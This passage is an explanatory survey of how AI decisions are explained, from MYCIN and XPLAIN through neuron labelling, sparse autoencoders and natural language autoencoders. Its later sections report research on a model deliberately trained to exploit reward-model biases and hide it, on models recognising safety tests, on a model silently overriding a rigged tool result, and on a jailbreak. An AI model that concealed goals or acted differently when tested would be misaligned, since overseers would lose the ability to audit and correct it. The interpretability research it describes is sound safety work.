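A readable rule could also be misleading. Some of MYCIN's rules required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition came first to keep the program from asking about alcoholism in children, but in English it looks like medical evidence.

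Students also couldn't learn from MYCIN why a doctor would consider one diagnosis before another. The program tried the rules for a given question in the order the group had entered them, so there was often no medical reason for the order.

The doctors hadn't written their reasons down, and when Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often couldn't. Clancey suggests that experienced doctors skip the intermediate steps because these are usually the same from one patient to the next.

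It is also hard to say how much of the reasoning an explanation should include. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds, but most readers are satisfied much earlier. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know, such as that people don't want black teeth. But a false explanation can do this too. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose" as a way to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this mechanism, but Clancey says it is still a useful memory aid.

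Clancey also wrote a program that gave better explanations of 40 of the meningitis rules. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defenses. The explanations were better because Clancey had added medical knowledge about how infections develop, which MYCIN's rules didn't contain.

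### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Another user didn't know whether kidneys that were steadily abnormal counted as "stable", and needed to know what the programmers had meant even though the question was in plain English.

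The program could describe its own code in English. When asked how it checked for high calcium, it gave two steps: setting a reduction factor to 0.75 and adding the condition to a list of reasons. The second step is bookkeeping that a doctor doesn't need to hear about. The description also left out why calcium matters. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

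His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of its reasons. He gave it two kinds of knowledge:

- *Facts about causes.* Both low potassium and a high dose of digitalis make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. High calcium has the same effect.
- *Principles of treatment.* If a patient has a condition that can cause the same danger as a drug, give less of the drug.

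XPLAIN combined the principle with the facts to produce separate instructions for potassium and calcium. It also linked each instruction to the reasons for it, so when a user asked why the new program requested the potassium level, the program could describe the danger and say that it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that referred back to potassium.

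Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake in the old program that a perfect English translation of it would have repeated. The program had treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. This didn't fit XPLAIN's principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease instead slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys.

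Swartout (1983) concludes that XPLAIN's better explanations came more from its record of design decisions than from more sophisticated English. For arithmetic, he abandoned English because formulas in words are long and ambiguous. XPLAIN instead printed D2 = D1 × C and listed the meaning and value of each symbol: D1 was the dose before the adjustment (0.25), C was the reduction constant (0.8), and D2 was the dose after the adjustment (0.20).

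Both MYCIN and the digitalis program show that translation into English doesn't add a justification that the original lacks. But Swartout's remedy depends on having the reasons before the program exists. He also considered analyzing a finished program to recover the principles behind it. He expected this to take just as much knowledge of the subject, with the added difficulty that the same code might fit several principles. Anyone who explains a trained neural network has to work backwards like this, because training doesn't leave a record of reasons like XPLAIN's.

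### Explanations that readers can question

A program with the right knowledge still has to work out what the user wants to know. The history of MYCIN's explanations reports that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had been discussed. MYCIN largely ignored the earlier conversation, so users had to state each question in full. By 1993, Clancey had come to think he should have treated explanation as a negotiation between the program and its user rather than the delivery of finished knowledge.

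Weld and Bansal propose building explanation systems around this kind of exchange. Like Sarkar, they think that simplifying an explanation makes it less faithful, so readers of a simple one can't tell whether it conceals something important. Weld and Bansal suggest giving a simple explanation first and letting readers ask for more until they are satisfied. A reader could:

- change the contrast ("why didn't you predict class C?");
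- ask for more detail about one group, such as women over 50;
- ask which training examples had the most influence on the decision;
- ask for the smallest change that would reverse it;
- add or remove a concept that the explanation uses;
- change the input and see what happens;
- correct the model.

They illustrate this with an imagined conversation about a program that tells dogs from fish. The program correctly labels a picture as a fish and highlights the parts of the image that counted most. The user suspects the program is relying on the background, and asks for the training images that most influenced the result. These images contain sea anemones, as the picture's background does, but they also suggest that the program recognizes clownfish. To make sure, the user removes the background and runs the program again. By intervening on the input, the user no longer has to take the explanation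 on trust.

Keenan and Sokol (2023) say in *Mind the Gap!* that researchers have widely adopted Miller's finding about contrasts but mostly neglected people's desire for dialogue. Letting readers stop when they are satisfied is also risky, because people easily overestimate their own understanding. They may miss a mistake that one more question would have revealed.

Weld and Bansal wrote their example in English only for illustration, and thought a graphical interface would probably work better. For the fish, they are probably right, since the most useful answers were pictures. The refused loan applicant might do better with words. She could ask whether she would get the loan if she cut her debt payments by €200 a month, a question the designer of a menu might not have thought of. But the system should answer by running the loan rule again with payments of €400, which gives an approval, rather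 than by writing a reply that only sounds right.

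## Describing the parts of a neural network in words

A trained network has no written rule like the lender's, so researchers often divide the network into parts and label them in English. The part they usually label is the *neuron*, a node in the network's inner layers. A neuron's activation on a given input is a single number, and the label is supposed to describe what makes that number large.

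### From examples to a score

The standard procedure is automated, so it can cover every neuron in a network. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and pick out the excerpts on which a neuron is most active. They show these to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short description such as "names of cities". Another model, the *simulator*, uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in some further excerpts. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the neuron's real activations.

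The describing half of this procedure came first, for networks that process images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which collects the image regions E that most excite a neuron and looks for the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability of the phrase given those regions, and p(d) is its probability as a description of any neuron. A model trained on people's descriptions estimates both. The number λ controls how heavily the formula penalizes generic phrases. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "a dog's snout" has 0.05 and 0.0005. "Animal" is more likely for these regions, but its probability is only twice its general value, while that of "a dog's snout" is 100 times its general value. With λ = 1,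 MILAN therefore picks "a dog's snout".

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that still responded to faces in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. They also made a classifier that had learned to rely on misleading captions more robust by deleting its neurons that responded to printed text. But they mainly checked the descriptions by comparing them with people's, and people who look at the same pictures may make the same mistakes.

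Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, added the test by prediction in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. By default, they scored each description on five excerpts that strongly excited the neuron and five random ones. Descriptions of 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* described this result as managing to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons. When the researchers used only random excerpts, the number fell to 732. Descriptions by human contractors also scored poorly, so the low scores were not due only to GPT-4's writing.

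### What a high score leaves open

The score is a correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cities and weakly to board games. Here are its activations on one sentence, with the predictions that follow from two descriptions:

| | Fans | in | Paris | watch | chess | Correlation |
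|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "board games" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

To get the first score, we subtract the average, which is 2 in each row, from every number. The actual activations become −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 and the predictions −2, −2, 8, −2, −2. Multiplying each activation by its prediction and adding the products gives 60. The squares add up to 48 for the activations and 80 for the predictions, so the correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

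That is close to perfect, although the description misses one of the two things the neuron responds to. The description "board games" also gets one of the two right, but it scores exactly 0. The correlation depends mostly on getting the largest activations right, so a description can score high even if it misses a weaker second meaning.

The sentence also can't distinguish "names of cities" from "European capitals" or "words beginning with P", since each of these fits Paris and no other word in it. More excerpts would help, but only if they include the right cases. Suppose the neuron actually responds to European capitals. Its top excerpts are full of Paris, Rome and Madrid, and random excerpts seldom mention any city, so the test will rarely include a sentence about Chicago, where the neuron doesn't activate. "Names of cities" will therefore lose hardly any points for being too broad.

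The score also doesn't measure how the neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron might respond reliably to cities while the model's answers about cities depend on other neurons, just as the transistors tracked the brightness of a pixel without setting it.

### Stricter tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested for both problems in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on *all and only* the texts that refer to a concept. The claim is wrong if the neuron is inactive on a text that refers to the concept (a false positive) or active on one that doesn't (a miss). They also replaced a neuron's activation on one text with its activation on another, and checked whether the model then behaved as if the concept had changed.

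They applied these tests to the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the predicted effect. The failed interventions are weaker evidence against the descriptions than the error rates, because one neuron out of 307,200 may represent what its description says and still be too small a part of the network to change an answer by itself.

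Nobody has a known correct description of a real neuron to compare a proposed one against. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore built functions that resemble parts of trained networks, with complications such as noise and exceptions. Language models described what each function does, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the known truth. In the most interesting method, a language model chose its own inputs, observed the outputs and revised its guess. It could sometimes work out a function's structure, but the models' descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behavior and miss local details. The description in the Paris example had the same weakness, since it covered cities and left out chess.

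Later methods changed both the models and the test. Choi and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models specifically to write descriptions and to predict activations from them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a sorting test instead of a correlation. A model describes a neuron, then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples, 10 where the neuron is active and 10 where it is inactive. Guessing would get about half of them right.

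The sorting test penalizes false positives, at least when the silent examples include some that fit the description. A description that misses a neuron's second meaning can still score well, because the test samples active examples in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron. If cities and board games are equally common and produce activations of 8 and 2, about eight of the ten active examples will be about cities. "Names of cities" then sorts those eight and the ten silent examples correctly, which gives it a score of 18 out of 20, or 0.9.

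Something like this happens with real neurons. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Google language model. The neuron's description scored 0.93 on a measure of this general kind. The neuron responds to mathematical notation, but also to everyday prose, and DUNE's method for dividing neurons into narrower subunits split it into 24. This suggests that one phrase can score well without describing everything a neuron responds to. It doesn't prove that the neuron has 24 meanings, since another neuron, whose description scored only 0.64, was also split into 24 subunits.

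### Why one neuron may answer to several things

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been the *superposition hypothesis*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes superposition as features sharing neurons, so that a limited number of neurons can encode many more features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 firing together might mean "chair".

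If each concept is represented by a pair of neurons, a network with four neurons could represent six concepts, with each neuron taking part in three of them. A network with 512 neurons could represent 130,816. But concepts can be confused when several occur together. If all four neurons in the smaller network are active, this could mean the concepts for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for 1–3 and 2–4. Superposition is therefore useful only if few of the concepts are present at a time. This is usually true of text, since a paragraph about cats, for example, seldom also mentions chess or tetracycline.

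If networks do this, a neuron is the wrong thing to describe, and researchers should describe the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for them. It is a second network that turns an activation x (here the whole list of numbers at one layer) into a longer list f₁, f₂, ... and then rebuilds x from it:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + ...

Each d is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalizes the total size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. For the four-neuron network, a successful autoencoder would find six directions, one for each pair. Researchers then describe and score these learned features as they do neurons.

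*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many readable features from a language model with a single layer. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), the layer's 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features, and a later project extracted about 34 million from Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. Describing each of those 34 million features in ten words would take 340 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about two and a half years to read them.

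The features were also less clean than they first looked. According to *God Help Us*, a feature labeled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion, and different teams got different features from the same model. Sparse autoencoders can even find readable features in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Another response is to train networks whose neurons are easier to describe, as *Sparse Transformer* does. All 20 neurons sampled and examined by hand responded to something specific, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. A conventional network that predicted text equally well scored only 0.605 on the sorting test.

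*Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that superposition makes them polysemantic. A neuron can also look disordered because nobody has found the right description for it.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Nick Cammarata, who worked on both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL project, now thinks this is what happened with the neuron for cats and cars. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that excite this neuron. When he finally spent a few seconds asking what the cats and cars had in common, he saw a V shape.

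The new description predicts responses that "cats and cars" doesn't. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times, pool tables also excite it, but a Doberman's face doesn't. These cases are good evidence for a shared shape, though they don't show that every V shape excites the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Huang and colleagues' all-and-only test could measure how much of the neuron's behavior the shape accounts for.

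Cammarata found a similar case in a language model, where a neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali, and to web addresses written in an encoding that looks like random letters. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, the meanings of such a neuron are related. But someone who knew only that this neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself", so its description still needs a separate clause for each meaning.

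Cammarata also argues that InceptionV1 was an unlucky choice of network to study. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He says that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are interpretable in a network with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. This is hard to explain if InceptionV1 mixed concepts only because it had too few neurons.

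His figures for language models are preliminary. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his estimates for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters: about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%. A *pole* is a neuron's positive or negative direction. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main job each.

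Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, as thezvi points out about a similar jump to 90%. The old figure counts neurons whose description passed a threshold for predicting activations, while the new one counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning. Better tools and the easier criterion probably each account for part of the rise.

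Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a related objection. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. This dispute is partly about words, and a reader who wants to predict the neuron's behavior can ignore it and ask how long a description must be to pass a strict test.

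Two publications from November 2026 give the hypothesis some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes, which an average score would hide.

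*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B activates on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Bible. The answers are John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

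Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't establish that neurons have single meanings, because a neuron could still add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another. It does show that some apparent disorder comes from describing only half of what a neuron does.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

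If a neuron's description needs a clause for each branch, an explainer should be able to write more than one clause. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides this job among several language-model agents. One agent lists everything the top excerpts might have in common. Another splits this list into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. The last agent rewrites each group's description, tests how well the new version predicts the neuron's activations, and tries again. The scores barely improve after about five rounds.

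NeuronScope found between 4.5 and 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models from Google and Alibaba. These numbers depend on how the method divides meanings, and Cammarata might well merge some of the groups.

In every layer that Liu and colleagues tested, rewriting raised the average correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Even a correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The main comparison is with the same system without the rewriting step, so it shows that feedback helps but doesn't measure the benefit of allowing several descriptions. Each description only has to predict the excerpts in its own group, so the list of descriptions can be incomplete even if every group scores well.

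### From parts to a process

Even a complete and accurate list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. Suppose a lender's network contained three perfectly described neurons, which detect a missed payment, debts above 20% of income, and debts above 40% of income. The network might refuse people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, or who have missed a payment and have debts above 20%. But another network with the same three neurons could refuse everyone whose debts exceed 20%. The first network would approve an applicant with no missed payments and debts at 30% of her income, while the second would refuse her. Their neurons have identical descriptions but connect to the decision differently.

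*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes whole chains of neurons. For a set of similar prompts, it estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's most likely next words and discards those below a threshold. For each remaining neuron, it records which earlier words made the neuron active and which next words the neuron made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar records, and language models write and score descriptions of each group's inputs and effects.

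Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In later layers, a description based on nearby words would often miss what caused the activation.

They tried ADAG on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers had already analyzed these by hand and found that models first recall the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. ADAG recovered interpretable groups for the steps. The table shows how well human and automatic descriptions predicted the behavior of some of the groups, as correlations:

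| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, automatic | Effects, human | Effects, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say "Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight groups | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions did about as well as the human ones on inputs and better on effects. This comparison probably makes them look better than they are, because ADAG writes several candidates and keeps the one with the best score.

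A chain like this is much closer to an explanation than a list of labels. It shows why the model said Austin (it had connected Dallas with Texas), and it lets us predict what an intervention will do. If someone suppresses the Texas group and activates a matching group for California, the model should answer Sacramento. Arora and colleagues also report finding groups responsible for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, in this case to give harmful medical advice. They could steer the model's behavior through these groups, which is better evidence for a description than fit alone.

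But the chain covers only one kind of question, and the researchers knew from earlier work what to look for. They also chose the number of groups by hand. The contributions are estimates from the model's gradients (how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly), so changing an activation by a large amount might have a different effect. The threshold removes any neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the combined score of the top five next words. It would remove a thousand neurons that contribute 0.1% each, although together they could matter as much as everything in the chain.

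Nanda's main worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who wants to know why the model said Austin can accept the risk of an incomplete description, but an auditor who has to certify that the model contains no such plan can't rely on the two neurons' descriptions, even if both are correct.

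## Translating a network's internal states into text

A neuron's label has to fit every text on which the neuron is active, and describing a chain like the one from Dallas to Austin takes many labels. Newer methods instead describe the network's state at one token in a single run. Researchers record the whole activation at that token, usually thousands of numbers, and have a language model write in English what those numbers represent.

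### Putting an activation into a prompt

The first versions relied on abilities that language models already had. For example, researchers run a model on "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" and copy its activation at the last word. They then start a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replace one of that run's activations with the copy. If the model continues with "Paris", the copied activation presumably contained something about Paris. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes. Neither needs training if both runs use the same model, but if the models differ, someone first has to fit a conversion between their activations.

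LatentQA trains the second model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers know. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells the assistant to put a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers take activations from this conversation, ask how the assistant engages the user, and train the second model to answer that it presents such paradoxes. Models trained this way are called *activation oracles*. They do better if they are first trained to reproduce a text from its activations.

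But researchers can only train an oracle on questions they can answer, and a question can suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced a false story about memorable brand names. The training recipe was very simple, so better oracles are probably possible.

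### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method called the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which uses two language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The method requires neither questions nor known answers. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the setup as three copies of one model:

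- The *target* supplies the activations and never changes.
- The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in all.
- The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a small learned adjustment at the end.

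Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method scores the text by how well the reconstructor can work backwards from it. The *reconstruction loss* L is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To calculate ‖h − ĥ‖², we subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares this loss with how much the activations vary in the first place:

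FVE = 1 − L / V

The variance V is the average of ‖h − h̄‖², where h is an activation and h̄ is the average activation. If the loss L is 0.15 and V is 0.50, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would have a loss of 0.50 and an FVE of 0.

Plain copies of the target can't do either job. The verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. They cut passages off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would need to notice to predict the next word. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need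 to complete the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude receives the passage but not the activation, so these summaries are guesses about what the target represents. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

The second stage is *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. If one description leads to an error of 0.12 and another to 0.20, training makes descriptions like the first more likely. The reconstructor also learns to rebuild the activation more accurately from the same descriptions. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of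 the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The two models could develop a private code in which a meaningless string of words stands for a particular activation. In early experiments without a warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Besides the warm start, the researchers use a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In this kind of training, the penalty normally grows as a model's word choices drift from those of its starting version. Here, it keeps the text close to readable English.

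Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by shuffling the paragraphs of the descriptions, paraphrasing them, and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly. A code that depended on the exact English words would not have worked after translation, so this is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers still think much longer training would probably produce a code.

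### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Munigety (2026) points out in *From Correlation to Cause* that an NLA's description, like a neuron's label, can mention a concept the network doesn't use. An intervention can test whether the network uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

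The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. Calling this difference Δ, they replaced the activation h at the line break with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At α = 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

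The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

Adding a "mouse" direction may simply make a model write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name a number for the model to give. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but under the model's instructions, even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token of the instructions. The model then gave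 odd numbers much more often. However, the setting is artificial, and the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to appear in its public version.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language long before the model wrote in it and almost never mentioned the other four.

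This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the best evidence for NLAs among their case studies, because the descriptions led to a guess that the researchers could check outside the model. The researchers doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

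In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how strongly internal features influence an answer, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Their reading is reasonable, but the evidence about planning is thin because it consists of a few words at one token.

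### Signs that a model has recognized a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test *evaluation awareness*. A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it might be in a test, but its activations may also represent this possibility when the text doesn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, none of the transcripts contained an explicit statement of the suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The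 rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, since each has 50 descriptions and one mention is enough. The ordinary conversations also had 50 descriptions each, so the comparison with them is fair. But a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested, and the researchers recommend using the numbers only to compare conditions.

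The researchers also tested whether the measure responds to changes that should affect it. For 11 evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to sound more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were too small to be meaningful. On six evaluations, they also added or subtracted a direction in activation space that they had linked to evaluation awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly each time.

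The measure did badly on the one evaluation where the model often stated its suspicion, a simulation in which it could blackmail an engineer. The NLA detected awareness in fewer transcripts than the model stated it in. This was partly because the 50 tokens were a small sample from responses of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention a test. So when an NLA detects no awareness, that is weak evidence that there is none.

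### An audit with and without an NLA

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

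The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model internally represented its odd habits as exploiting known biases. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

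This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs also didn't help it find significantly more of the individual habits. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs are therefore most useful when auditors can't get the data that caused a behavior, or when no particular data caused it.

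The result also depended on the choice of layer. Each NLA works only on the layer it was trained on, and the successful one used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the habits but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might have to train several NLAs to find a useful layer.

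### True themes and false details

Many of the specific claims in these descriptions are false. The description of the carrot couplet, for example, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is nowhere in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the accuracy of Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 by type of claim:

| Type of claim | Example | True of the text |
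|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | It mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The false claims are usually related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean record that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that repeat across descriptions and check them with other methods.

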